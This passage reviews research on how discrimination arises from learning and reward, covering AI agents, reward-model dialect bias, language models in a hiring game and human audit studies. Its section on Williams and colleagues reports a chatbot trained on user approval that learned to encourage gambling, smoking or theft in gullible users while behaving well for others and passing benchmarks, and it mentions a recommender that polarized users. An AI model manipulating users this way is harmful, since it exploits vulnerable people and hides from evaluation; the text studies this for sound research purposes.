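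The preference persisted in the test communities because the agents' weights no longer changed. Agents without memory had no way to discover that colour had stopped mattering. Agents with memory could have discovered this by tracking badges, but in a biased training community, tracking badges had added little reward beyond what agents could get by relying on colour. The four-pixel badges were also much harder to notice than a player's colour.

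In the test community, colour predicted nothing and the agents' colour preference brought no reward. To someone who observed an agent only there, the preference would look like a habit copied from data, or like one of Becker's tastes for discrimination, even though the agent had learned it entirely from reward. The lack of a present payoff is therefore poor evidence that a bias was inherited.

There is strong evidence that reward caused the preference. The agents did not imitate human decisions, and every community had the same number of purple bots and the same number of paddlers. The communities differed only in how strongly colour was linked to rowing, and discrimination grew as that link strengthened. The index uses absolute values, so it does not show which colour an agent favoured, and the counts also reflect the bots' choices because it takes two to fill a boat. But neither problem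 would easily produce a steady rise in discrimination with training bias.

The bots' behaviour was also fixed, so they could not respond to discrimination. People whom employers repeatedly pass over may stop investing in skills, as in Arrow's model. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues write that it is unknown how much statistical discrimination contributes to discrimination in society.

### A language model that singles out exploitable users

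In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied a chatbot that could earn more approval by treating some users badly. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model whose safety training had made almost all its replies unproblematic, and trained it further on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

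In the main experiment, simulated users told the chatbot about a temptation such as gambling, smoking or theft. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote 76,800 opening situations, each with a user profile and a message. A separate copy of Llama played the users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. In each round of training, the researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They adjusted the chatbot's weights to make replies like those in the thumbs-up group more likely and replies like those in the thumbs-down group less likely, then collected new conversations with the updated chatbot.

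Some users were "gameable", meaning the chatbot could win their approval by encouraging their harmful habits. Their profiles implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other users' profiles described independent people. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits and kept giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the gameable share shrank.

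This resembles accurate statistical discrimination. The chatbot uses the profile, in place of group membership, to predict which reply will earn approval, and the people it treats worse reward it for that treatment.

However, a language model could already associate the word "gullible" with people who are easy to exploit. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version in which half the users were gameable and the profiles differed only in favourite colour. Gameable users liked red, with details such as a lucky red armband, and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red faster than it had learned to target gullible users. They suspect that the word "gullible" had made the original model more careful, so it tried harmful replies less often.

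In another version, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the chatbot had to infer which kind it was talking to from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of conversations with other users. The other users were harmed because the chatbot couldn't reliably tell them apart from gameable ones, much as a capable applicant can lose out when an employer relies on a noisy test.

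Williams and colleagues expect these percentages to depend on how common gameable users are. Suppose that encouraging a habit raises expected reward only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. When half of all users are gameable, a slight clue is enough. When 2 percent are, the clue must be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. The profiles in the 2 percent experiment could be that reliable because the researchers wrote different traits for the two types. Age or dialect would be a far weaker clue to a real person's gullibility, so the experiment does not show that a chatbot would target a demographic group when so few of its members are exploitable.

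Standard benchmarks did not detect the targeting. Williams and colleagues gave the trained models two tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and one of toxic language. Models trained with 2 percent gameable users scored no differently from the original model. The tests consist of quiz questions, requests for feedback on work and unfinished sentences, so they contain nothing like the cues that triggered the harmful replies. Averaging would also hide the problem, because even on a test drawn from the training users, harming every gameable user and nobody else would raise the overall rate of harmful replies by only two percentage points.

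Scores often barely changed even when every user in training was gameable, so the clues were not the only reason. A better check is to show the chatbot two users who differ only in the suspected clue.

The favourite-colour version is the best evidence that reward caused the unequal treatment. Human text gives a model little reason to encourage a gambler who owns a red armband and discourage one who owns a blue stress ball. Swapping the two colours would make the test stronger. The model did learn from human text how to write persuasive encouragement, but training on approval taught it when to do so. Harmful behaviour also increased when Williams and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, on simulated feedback.

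Williams and colleagues argue that the danger requires only a small minority of people who reward harmful replies. This seems plausible, but the experiment involved no real users, so it can't show how large that minority is or how easily a chatbot could recognize it. The researchers also decided in advance which users were exploitable, whereas an agent may itself create the differences between users that it exploits. In a simulation from *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023), a news recommender learned to polarize users early because its later recommendations then succeeded more consistently.

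### Reward models that score groups differently

In these experiments, the researchers deliberately linked group membership to reward. When a developer trains a chatbot with a reward model, that link can arise unintentionally, for instance because human raters gave lower scores to replies that sounded like a group they disliked.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models for such a bias against African American English. They took 1,843 prompts from a standard benchmark, each with a better and a worse reply, and used rule-based software to translate them from mainstream English into African American English. The models' accuracy in picking the better reply fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. When the prompt was in African American English, all 17 scored replies in mainstream English higher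 than replies in that dialect.

All 17 reward models also scored the original mainstream texts above the translations, but clumsy translation may partly explain this. On 2,365 pairs of human-written or transcribed texts, nine of the models scored African American English higher, six scored mainstream English higher, and two showed no clear difference. This result is also inconclusive, because those texts were mostly social media posts without a prompt, which reward models do not normally score.

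A later study, *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026), found an even less consistent pattern. It gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in mainstream English and African American English, with the same correct answer after both versions. Eight models scored the two versions differently on average, but all ten scored mainstream English higher on some kinds of problem and African American English higher on others. The differences were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation for any kind of problem.

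Explicit statements of identity also affect reward models' scores. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* placed phrases such as "I am a woman" before replies and found racial and gender biases. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and can systematically reward harmful stereotypes.

The source of such biases is less clear. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) attributes them mainly to the preference data, meaning the human or automated judgements of which reply is better, because reward models built on different pretrained models had similar biases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces differences between reward models to the pretrained models underneath them, using experiments that held the source and amount of preference data fixed. Both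 could be right, since the second paper is about values in general, not bias for or against a group.

A reward model can inherit a bias from its data, and a chatbot trained on that model's scores can then learn the same bias from reward. This complicates the distinction between learned and inherited bias.

### Does the bias reach the trained model?

*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) argues that unfairness in a reward model could pass to the language model trained with it. Whether this happens depends partly on what the scores are used to compare.

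GRPO, a common training method, has the language model write several replies to one prompt. It then subtracts their average score from each reply's score and divides by the standard deviation. If a reward model adds 0.24 to every reply to a white user, the subtraction removes the bonus, so it has no effect on training. *The Dialect Tax* compares the same answer under two versions of a prompt, and the dialect gap it reports would not by itself teach a model anything under GRPO. Mire and colleagues found higher scores for mainstream replies to the same prompt, which would affect what the model learns because they change which reply scores highest.

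The hiring agent is more exposed to a constant penalty for hiring from B because it chooses between two finalists in the same case. The penalty would therefore remain after the subtraction and change the decision.

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training a model on a group-sensitive reward. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pretrained model, on 10,000 prompts from conversations that never referred to people, then ran 1,000 steps of GRPO with a widely used type of reward model. The GRPO prompts came in pairs that differed only in whether they described someone as Black or white, or as female or male. Each pair made a request whose answer should not depend on that difference, such as a request for cooking instructions.

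In an initial check, the reward model scored identical replies under both versions of a prompt. It gave the higher score under the white version 69 percent of the time and under the male version 74 percent of the time. The average advantage was about 0.24 points for both race and gender.

That advantage depended on which group the reply was written for. Switching the user in the prompt from Black to white raised the score by 0.331 for replies that the language model had written to a white user, and by 0.153 for replies written to a Black user. Half the difference, about 0.09, is a bonus for matching a reply to the group in its prompt. The equivalent bonus for gender was about 0.15. GRPO cancels the constant advantage but not the matching bonus, so it rewards a model for writing differently to different groups.

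The trained model became less even-handed. Before GRPO, replies written for one group scored almost the same under that group's prompt as replies written for the other group, once software had swapped words such as "he" and "she". After GRPO, the scores diverged. The model's yes-or-no decisions about people also differed more between groups than those of any of four variants the researchers trained for comparison. Three other language models, acting as judges, gave it the lowest marks for consistent advice and tone and for treating people as equally capable.

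Those four variants help to show that the reward was responsible. They started from the same model and used the same prompts, but their training objectives discouraged differences between the two versions of a prompt. Bias grew more slowly in all four, but it still grew, so part of the increase may have another cause. The starting model gave everybody unhelpful answers, so it could not treat the groups very differently, and greater capability may have brought out associations that Qwen had already learned from human text. Training the same model with a reward known to score both groups alike would help to separate these explanations.

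The experiment also does not show a dislike passing from raters to a model. The part of the reward that looks most like a taste is the constant advantage for white and male prompts, and GRPO removes it. The part that affected training favours tailoring replies to either group. Raters might reward such tailoring out of prejudice, because of beliefs about what each group needs, or without noticing. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn unequal treatment from a group-sensitive reward, but weaker evidence that the reward carries raters' tastes.

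For dialect, the link from reward model to trained model is still an inference, since neither Mire and colleagues nor Elle trained a model on the scores they measured. Pretraining is a competing explanation. Elle tested nine pretrained models before any training on reward and found that they were worse at predicting African American English. On average, they gave each word or word fragment a little over half the probability they gave one in the mainstream version of the text. Finished models were also about 3 percentage points less accurate on reasoning problems in African American English, a gap that could have begun before any training on reward.

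## Experiments in which the groups are equal

In the boat race and the chatbot experiments, group membership predicted reward, so the agents that relied on it had learned a real pattern. In other experiments, researchers make every group equally rewarding without telling the decision-maker, so any difference it infers between the groups is a mistake.

### How one bad hire becomes a lasting belief

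Take the hiring agent again, and let 90 percent of hires from either group turn out well. Suppose the agent starts with an estimate of one half for each group, as though it had already seen one good and one bad hire from both, and always hires from the group with the higher estimate. One possible run goes like this:

| Vacancy | Hired from | Outcome | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
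| Start | | | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | B | Bad | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | A | Good | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | A | Good | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 4 | A | Bad | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 5 | A | Good | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 40 | A | Good | 0.88 | 0.33 |

By vacancy 40, the agent has hired 39 workers from A, 35 of them good, and its estimate for A is nearly right. Its estimate for B is still based on one hire. Group A had a bad hire too, at vacancy 4, but two good hires had already raised the agent's estimate for A enough that it kept hiring from A.

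The agent can fall into this trap without a single bad hire. If its first hire is a good one from A, the estimate for A rises to 0.67 while B stays at 0.50, and the agent will consider B again only if A's failures catch up with A's successes. The chance of a good first hire is 0.9, and the chance that failures never catch up after that is 8/9, so there is at least an 80 percent chance that the agent will keep hiring from the first group it tries forever. The trap is most likely where good workers are common, because if only 10 percent of hires turned out well, the first hire would usually fail and the agent would try the other group.

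In *Experience-Based Discrimination*, Lepage (2024) tested a model of this trap in an experimental labour market and found support for its main predictions. In the field, Benson and Lepage (2025) found that managers' chance experiences with workers affected the race of the people they hired later, and that early bad experiences with Black workers led to particularly large and lasting falls in Black hiring. But real managers already have opinions about race, and a bad experience may have had more effect on those who expected one, a problem that experiments with invented groups avoid.

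### People choosing among invented groups

In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration*, Bai, Fiske and Griffiths started with a simulated agent that explores more than the one in the table. It uses Thompson sampling, a standard method for bandit problems. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each group's possible success rates. For each choice, it draws one value at random from each distribution and picks the group with the highest draw. A group it has hardly tried has a wide distribution, so its draw is sometimes high enough that the agent tries that group again.

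The distribution for each group is Beta(α, β), where α is one plus the group's successes and β is one plus its failures. Its average is α / (α + β), the same estimate as in the table. With four untried groups, each has a 25 percent chance of being chosen next. One good result raises a group's chance to 40 percent, and one bad result lowers it to 10 percent. If the agent has had ten good results from one group, one bad result from another and no results from the other two, it picks the group with the bad result about 1 percent of the time.

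Bai and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 40 choices each, with a 90 percent success rate for all four groups. The agent settled on one group by chance and underestimated the others. When it picked groups at random, its estimates were more accurate. When the groups differed, with success rates of 10, 30, 50 and 90 percent, Thompson sampling found the best group and estimated most of the others well. The false beliefs therefore arise because maximizing reward doesn't require an accurate estimate of every group once the agent has found one that is good enough, not because the algorithm is poor.

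Two online experiments followed, with 2,404 participants in total. Participants visited a fictional city whose residents belonged to four groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, a participant picked someone from one group to help with a small business and earned a cent if it went well, which happened 90 percent of the time for every group. For other participants, the program picked the people at random. At the end, everyone estimated how many times out of 100 each group would earn them a point.

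| Participants | Estimates, from the best-rated group to the worst-rated |
| --- | --- |
| Experiment 1, chose for themselves | 86, 67, 57, 42 |
| Experiment 1, random choices | 93, 88, 83, 76 |
| Experiment 2, chose for themselves | 84, 72, 62, 52 |
| Experiment 2, random choices | 90, 84, 77, 68 |
| Experiment 2, saw another participant's choices and results | 89, 75, 65, 54 |

People who chose for themselves picked their favourite group 20 to 22 times on average and their least favourite 5 or 6 times. Sorting each person's estimates from high to low creates a gap even when the estimates differ only by chance, so the rows for random choices are the proper comparison. Compared with random choices, choosing for oneself lowered the estimate for the worst-rated group by 34 points in the first experiment and 16 in the second. The second experiment had about ten times as many people in each condition,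 so its smaller effect is probably more accurate.

The participants in the table's last row only watched the choices and results of someone else, yet they saw at least as large a difference between the groups as participants who made choices themselves. The lopsided sample was enough to pass on the false belief. An agent trained on another agent's hiring records could inherit bias in the same way.

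A follow-up experiment, *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes with Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, turned the game into a hiring task. Its 403 participants either recommended people from the four groups for 20 kinds of job or watched the mayor make random recommendations. Afterwards, the researchers asked them to imagine 100 new applicants from each group and say how many they would recommend for each job. Those who had made their own choices spread the jobs less evenly, so the bias carried over to new applicants. These participants also saw larger differences between the groups in traits such as warmth and competence, although the only feedback in the game was whether each hire fitted the job.

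### Firms that share their hiring records

Forty choices are few, but even a market with thousands of hires may fail to correct such errors. Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, show that whether it does depends on how many candidates each group has.

In their model, firms hire one after another, once each, and every firm can see the full record of earlier hires. A candidate has an observable characteristic x, such as an exam result, and a skill y that a firm learns only by hiring:

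y = θx + random error

The true value of θ is the same for the majority and the minority. Firms don't know this, so they estimate θ separately for each group, which is reasonable because a reference letter or a grade may mean something different for people from different backgrounds. Each firm then hires the candidate with the highest predicted skill. Each firm hires only once, so it gains nothing from exploring.

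Komiyama and Noda call a group "perpetually underestimated" if no firm ever hires from it after an initial phase in which firms must try both groups. They measure the damage by regret, the total skill that firms lose by not hiring the candidate with the best true prospects.

Their first theorem covers vacancies with one candidate from each group. Regret then grows roughly with the square root of the number of firms, so the loss per hire shrinks towards zero. The error corrects itself because a weak majority candidate eventually competes against a strong minority candidate, who gets the job despite the low estimate and improves the record.

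The second theorem covers vacancies with one minority candidate and more than log₂N majority candidates, where N is the number of firms. For 1,000 firms, ten majority candidates are enough. Under these conditions, there is a substantial chance that firms never hire from the minority again, and this chance falls very slowly, if at all, as N grows. Regret grows almost in proportion to N.

To see why, suppose x averages 3 with a standard deviation of 2, as in Komiyama and Noda's simulations, and an unlucky start leaves firms with an estimate of θ for the minority that is 0.3 of the true value. Firms then rate a strong minority candidate with an x of 5 the same as a majority candidate with an x of 1.5. About 23 percent of majority candidates score below 1.5, so the minority candidate has a 23 percent chance of getting the job against one majority rival. Against ten, all ten would have to score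 below 1.5, which happens less than once in a million vacancies.

In simulations with 1,000 firms and two minority candidates per vacancy, perpetual underestimation was rare with two majority candidates and became more frequent as the number of majority candidates rose to 10, 30 and 100. The firms in this model care only about their next hire, whereas a firm that expected to hire for years would have some reason to experiment. Komiyama and Noda suggest temporary support for the minority, ending once firms have enough data. The hiring agent's two finalists always have the same test score, so it never compares a strong B applicant with a weak A applicant and, unlike these firms, cannot correct its mistake by accident.

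### Language models as hiring consultants

Wu and colleagues gave the hiring game to language models. The prompt tells the model that it is a consultant to the mayor of Toma City and will earn a point for each good recommendation. In each of 40 rounds, it sees a vacancy, such as one for a doctor, and learns that a new Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki have applied. It names one of them and immediately finds out whether it earned the point. The prompt gives no other information about the applicants, and every hire has a 90 percent chance of success.

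The 20 jobs fall into four classes according to how warm and how competent people think their holders are. People rate doctors high on both and janitors low on both, and they see lawyers as competent but cold and childcare aides as warm but less competent. Each model played 30 games, each in a new conversation with the jobs in a new order. Most models played under two prompts, a "direct" one that asked for an answer straight away and one that asked them to reason in writing first.

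To measure how strongly the models sorted groups into kinds of job, Wu and colleagues define a stratification index. For each group in a game, let p₁ to p₄ be the shares of its hires that went to each job class. The entropy of those shares, a measure of how spread out they are, is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + p₄ log₂ p₄)

H is 2 if the group's hires are spread evenly over the four classes and 0 if they are all in one. The stratification index is 2 minus H, averaged over groups and then over games. It runs from 0 (no sorting) to 2 (each group confined to one class). The right-hand column below converts the index into the share of a group's hires that would be in its main job class if the rest were spread evenly over the other three.

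| Who assigned the jobs | Stratification index | Equivalent share in main class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random assignment | 0.25 | 53% |
| People | 0.84 | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning first | 0.89 | 78% |
| Average of the frontier models | 1.39 | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, direct | 1.79 | 97% |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 | 98% |

Even random assignment gets a nonzero score, because each group receives only about ten jobs, which rarely fall evenly into four classes. The frontier models (the strongest that Wu and colleagues tested from each developer in 2025) sorted the groups far more than people did, except for Qwen, which came close to the human level when it reasoned first. The result also held in two other settings, where models placed refugees in cities (an average index of 1.13) or conscripts in military branches (1.26). In those settings, the models earned no points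 and were only told to make as many successful placements as possible.

The index measures how groups are sorted into classes, but it doesn't detect when a group is excluded altogether. An agent that gave every job to a Tufa would show no stratification, because Tufas would fill all four classes. Low scores are therefore harder to interpret than high ones.

In every model family that Wu and colleagues compared, newer and larger models stratified more in the hiring game than their predecessors. With direct prompts, Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku, which was slightly below random assignment. The trend reversed on BBQ, a benchmark that uses single questions to test whether a model falls back on familiar stereotypes, and the models that did best on it tended to stratify most in the hiring game.

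Wu and colleagues suggest that better models respond more to past outcomes. A weak model may name groups more or less at random, while a strong one may recommend a Tufa as a doctor because an earlier Tufa did well in that job. This would also explain the contrast with BBQ, whose single questions provide no past outcomes to learn from. General capability probably drives both trends, so the correlation doesn't suggest that making a model fairer on BBQ would make it stratify more. But a good score on such a benchmark doesn't show that an agent will stay fair when it learns from its own decisions.

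### Did the models learn the pattern or bring it with them?

The names are invented, but a language model might still associate "Reku" with lawyers. To check, Wu and colleagues compared the games. If a model inherited an association between a group and a job, the same group should get that job in game after game. If the association came from early luck, it should vary between games, because each game starts in a fresh conversation and the luck differs.

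The measure compares how one group's hires were distributed over the job classes in two different games, then averages the result over all groups and pairs of games. It would be 0 if each group's distribution never changed and 1 if the distributions never overlapped. The average was 0.52 for the models and 0.47 for people.

As a benchmark for these figures, suppose each game matches the four groups to the four job classes independently and at random. A given group would then land in different classes in three quarters of all pairs of games, so its jobs should differ between games by at least about three quarters as much as two groups' jobs differ within one game. Wu and colleagues also measured this within-game difference.

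| Decision-maker | Difference between groups within a game | Three quarters of that | Difference for the same group between games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, invented groups | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Frontier model average, invented groups | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1, invented groups | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| OpenAI o3, invented groups | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o direct, real groups | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
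| GPT-4o reasoning first, real groups | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash direct, real groups | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoning first, real groups | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.30 |

The last four rows come from a version of the game with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants and jobs stereotypically associated with those groups. The models sorted these applicants about as strongly as they sorted applicants from the invented groups, but the same groups kept getting the same jobs. The measure therefore fell, as it should when a model has stereotypes to draw on. For the invented groups, the matches made by people and most models vary about as much as random matching predicts. The figure for o3 is below that benchmark, so some of its matches probably recurred.

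Claude Sonnet 4 with direct prompts is the clearest exception. It sorted almost as completely as o3, but its figure is only 0.30, as low as one of the figures for real groups. When it reasoned first, its figure rose to 0.61, the highest of any model.

Another test by Wu and colleagues helps to explain this. They gave five models one vacancy at a time, with no earlier results to learn from, and computed the stratification index over 400 pooled choices for each model and prompt type. All the values were below 0.25, their benchmark for random assignment, so they concluded that the models started without built-in associations. But chance produces an index of 0.25 in a game of 40 hires, and only about 0.02 when 400 choices are spread evenly over the groups.

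| Model, direct prompts | Index before any feedback | Difference for the same group between games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.036 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.104 | 0.56 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.142 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.190 | 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.234 | 0.30 |

Claude's initial lean is more than ten times what chance would produce. The order of the five models is exactly reversed between the two columns, so the more a model leaned before it had any results, the more its games resembled one another. Five models are too few to prove much, but most likely Claude began with a mild preference for matching certain names with certain jobs, and early successes then reinforced it until it stuck. At a 90 percent success rate, whatever a model tries first will usually seem to work. If so, Claude's discrimination would be partly inherited and partly learned. With written reasoning,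 the initial index was below 0.1 for all five models.

Matches could also vary between games without any learning from reward, because the prompt always lists the groups in the same order while the order of the jobs changes. A model could give the first kind of job it meets to Tufas, the next new kind to Aimas and so on, then keep to that scheme whatever the outcomes. It would sort the groups completely and its matches would vary from game to game, yet it would ignore reward. One could rule this out by replaying the same sequence of jobs with different outcomes and checking whether the matches change. Bai and colleagues did something similar with people. Participants who saw another person's choices with the results shuffled perceived somewhat smaller differences between groups than those who saw the results in their true order. The reduction was small, which suggests that the perceived differences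 came mostly from the lopsided choices and only partly from the order of the results.

Luck within a game may decide which group gets which job, but it doesn't explain why a model readily generalizes from one or two results. One of the paper's co-authors told *MIT Technology Review*, in an interview quoted by Tech Brew, that generalizing from limited data is "literally a lot of what they're optimized for". Human text is also full of stories in which people from one village are good at one trade, which may predispose a model to treat groups as specialized before it sees any results. The prompt encourages this by mentioning that jobs may need different skills and describing applicants only by their village. The content of the stereotype varies between games, but an inherited habit of forming stereotypes would be the same in every game, so the measure can't detect it.

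### A bias that earns nothing

In the main version of the game, a model's expected score is 36 out of 40 points whether it sorts the groups completely, picks at random, or hires only Wekis. Discrimination doesn't change the expected score, but pursuing reward can still produce discrimination, because repeating what worked is a sensible way to look for points and the results give the model no reason to stop.

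The boat race showed that a bias that earns no reward now need not have come from the data. But the agents' colour preference in that case had earned reward during training, whereas the preference here never earns any.

When the groups differ, the same habit can lower the agent's score. Wu and colleagues ran a version in which each group was best at one class of job, with a 90 percent success rate, and had rates of 85, 80 and 75 percent at the other three. Over the 40 rounds, picking at random earns 33 points on average, while always picking the best group earns 36. After the last round, the researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash which group was most likely to succeed at a job from each class. The models named the best group 26.3 percent of the time and the worst 23.3 percent, when guessing would give 25 percent for each.

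That result is weaker evidence of a complete failure to learn than it seems, because the task is hard. A model that spread its 40 hires evenly would try each group only two or three times in each class of job. If it then named the group with the best record, guessing when groups tied, it would be right only about a third of the time. The version with 80 rounds is stronger evidence. Spreading hires evenly would raise the success rate to about 39 percent, but the models, which knew they had 80 rounds, still named the best group only 26.2 percent of the time. They didn't use the extra rounds to explore. Of the changes that Wu and colleagues tried, a bonus for variety in hiring reduced the sorting most.

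### When feedback is slow or one-sided

The models in this game learn the result of every hire immediately, whether it is good or bad. Real employers learn results gradually, and some jobs reveal mainly successes or mainly failures. Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici (2026) show in *Early-Career Discrimination* that a small early disadvantage can fade or grow depending on which of the two a job reveals.

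In their basic model, an employer has one task and two workers, a and b, each of whom is either good or bad at it. The employer thinks a is slightly more likely to be good, say 51 percent against 50, and so starts with a. In what they call a breakthrough environment, such as sales or entertainment, good workers occasionally have a visible success and bad workers never do. While a has no success, the employer's opinion of a declines until it matches the opinion of b, after which the employer treats them equally. If a good worker averages one success a year, the decline from 51 to 50 percent takes about two weeks.

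In a breakdown environment, bad workers occasionally have a visible failure and good workers never do, as with airline pilots or routine surgery. Each day without a failure improves the employer's opinion of a. Worker b gets work only if a fails, so there is a 51 percent chance that b never works. A one-point difference in the initial estimates is enough to cause this, and the gap in expected earnings doesn't vanish as that difference shrinks towards zero. Bardhi and colleagues find that flexible wages don't solve the problem, because when jobs are scarce employers still hire the workers with the better prospects first.

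The customer-service agent's mark could resemble either environment. If it mostly records complaints, a preference for A will tend to reinforce itself, and if it mostly records outstanding work, the preference is more likely to fade. Each mark also takes six months to arrive, so if the company fills one vacancy a week, the agent makes about 26 hires before it learns anything. If it alternates between A and B during that time, it will start learning with about 13 results from each group, which protects well against a single unlucky hire. But if it takes the first name on the list and that name always belongs to A, it will start with 26 results from A and none from B.

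## Audit studies with matched applicants

Records of real hiring decisions are weak evidence of discrimination, because applicants from two groups may have differed in ways the employer noticed but the researcher cannot see. An audit study avoids this problem by comparing decisions about matched applicants who differ only in group membership. Economists call it a correspondence study when the applicants exist only on paper.

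### Changing only the name

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Most employers received four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, they randomly assigned a typically white name, such as Emily Walsh, to one résumé and a typically Black name, such as Lakisha Washington, to the other.

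Employers called back 9.65 percent of the applicants with white names and 6.45 percent of those with Black names. Bertrand and Mullainathan estimated that a white name raised the callback rate as much as eight more years of experience did. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.50 to 10.79 percent for white names, but only from 6.19 to 6.70 percent for Black names.

The researchers assigned the names at random, so nothing else on the résumés can explain the gap in callbacks. A name may also suggest social class, so they looked up how educated the mothers of children with each name tended to be. Within each combination of race and sex, résumés with names linked to better-educated mothers did not receive more callbacks.

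Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. They applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each in a different county, and sent four pairs of applications for each job. Overall, 24 percent of applications received a reply, and Black names lowered the chance of one by 2.1 percentage points. The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating and expected that at most about one of them was wrongly identified.

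Both studies show that the name changed some employers' decisions, but not why. Kline and colleagues write that they set out to measure unequal treatment "however motivated". As the earlier model showed, dislike, accurate beliefs and false beliefs can all produce the same hiring bar.

Kline and colleagues found larger racial gaps in industries where jobs involve more social interaction, which fits discrimination by customers. They also found smaller gaps at more profitable companies, which fits Becker's idea that prejudice costs money. But these companies differ in many other ways too, so the comparisons only hint at the causes. Bertrand and Mullainathan found no larger gap in jobs with more customer contact, although they had only a seventeenth as many applications and so were less able to detect one.

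### Qualities the résumé leaves out

In 1993, the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued that even a perfectly matched audit can mislead. A résumé omits much of what makes a good worker, and these qualities may vary more within one group than within the other, even if the group averages are the same.

Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, sets out the argument with a simple hiring rule. An employer calls an applicant back if the value of the résumé plus the omitted qualities exceeds a bar. Employers cannot see the omitted qualities, so one version of the model has each employer guess at them, with guesses that vary as much as the qualities do in that group. If they follow normal distributions,

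chance of a callback for a white applicant = Φ(x / σ_W)

chance of a callback for a Black applicant = Φ((x + γ) / σ_B)

Here x is how far the résumé's value lies above the bar, and σ_W and σ_B are the standard deviations of the omitted qualities. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The term γ is negative if employers discount Black applicants. Suppose γ is zero, σ_W is 1.5, and σ_B is 1.

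| Résumé's value | White applicants called back | Black applicants called back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One unit below the bar | 25% | 16% |
| At the bar | 50% | 50% |
| One unit above the bar | 75% | 84% |

A weak résumé succeeds only if the employer guesses that the omitted qualities are unusually good, and a strong one fails only if the guess is unusually bad. Both kinds of guess are more common for the more varied group. If that group is white applicants, an auditor who sent only weak résumés would report discrimination against Black applicants, and one who sent only strong résumés would report discrimination in their favour.

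Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, concludes that audits can find discrimination where none exists and hide it where it does. Whether the gaps in the table count as discrimination depends on the definition. An employer who follows this rule still treats identical résumés differently because of the name, much as Aigner and Cain's employers did when a test was less reliable for one group. Neumark accepts that one could call this statistical discrimination, but he regards it as an artefact of sending résumés from a narrow range of quality. Even if he is right, the name changed the decision, but his objection casts doubt on using résumés of one quality to judge how employers treat real applicants, who vary much more.

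Neumark's correction uses résumés of different quality. In the table, improving the résumé from one unit below the bar to one unit above moves z from −0.67 to 0.67 for white applicants and from −1 to 1 for Black applicants. If employers value a credential equally whoever holds it, only the difference in σ can explain why callbacks respond more strongly to quality for one group. The ratio of the two responses, 1.5, equals σ_W/σ_B, which lets researchers solve for γ.

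In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, callbacks depended less on credentials for Black applicants than for white applicants. Neumark estimates that the qualities left off the résumés varied 1.15 to 1.37 times as much among Black applicants as among white applicants, although the difference could be due to chance. On these estimates, employers' lower valuation of Black applicants lowered their callback rate by 5 to 9 percentage points, and the greater variance raised it by 3 to 6 points. The original gap of about 3 points would then understate the discrimination, but the margins of error are wide.

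In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, Neumark and Rich (2019) applied the correction to ten studies with suitable data. The housing market estimates were robust to it. Just over half of the labour market estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Some may have lost significance because the correction makes estimates less precise.

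Even a successful correction doesn't separate taste from belief, because γ includes employers' beliefs about group averages. The correction may also be wrong for the study it was first used on. Bertrand and Mullainathan suspect that some employers stop reading when they see a Black name. Credentials would then have less effect for Black applicants because some employers never read them, but the correction would attribute the smaller effect to greater variance. Neumark checks whether the effects of all credentials shrink by the same proportion, but unread résumés would produce roughly that pattern too.

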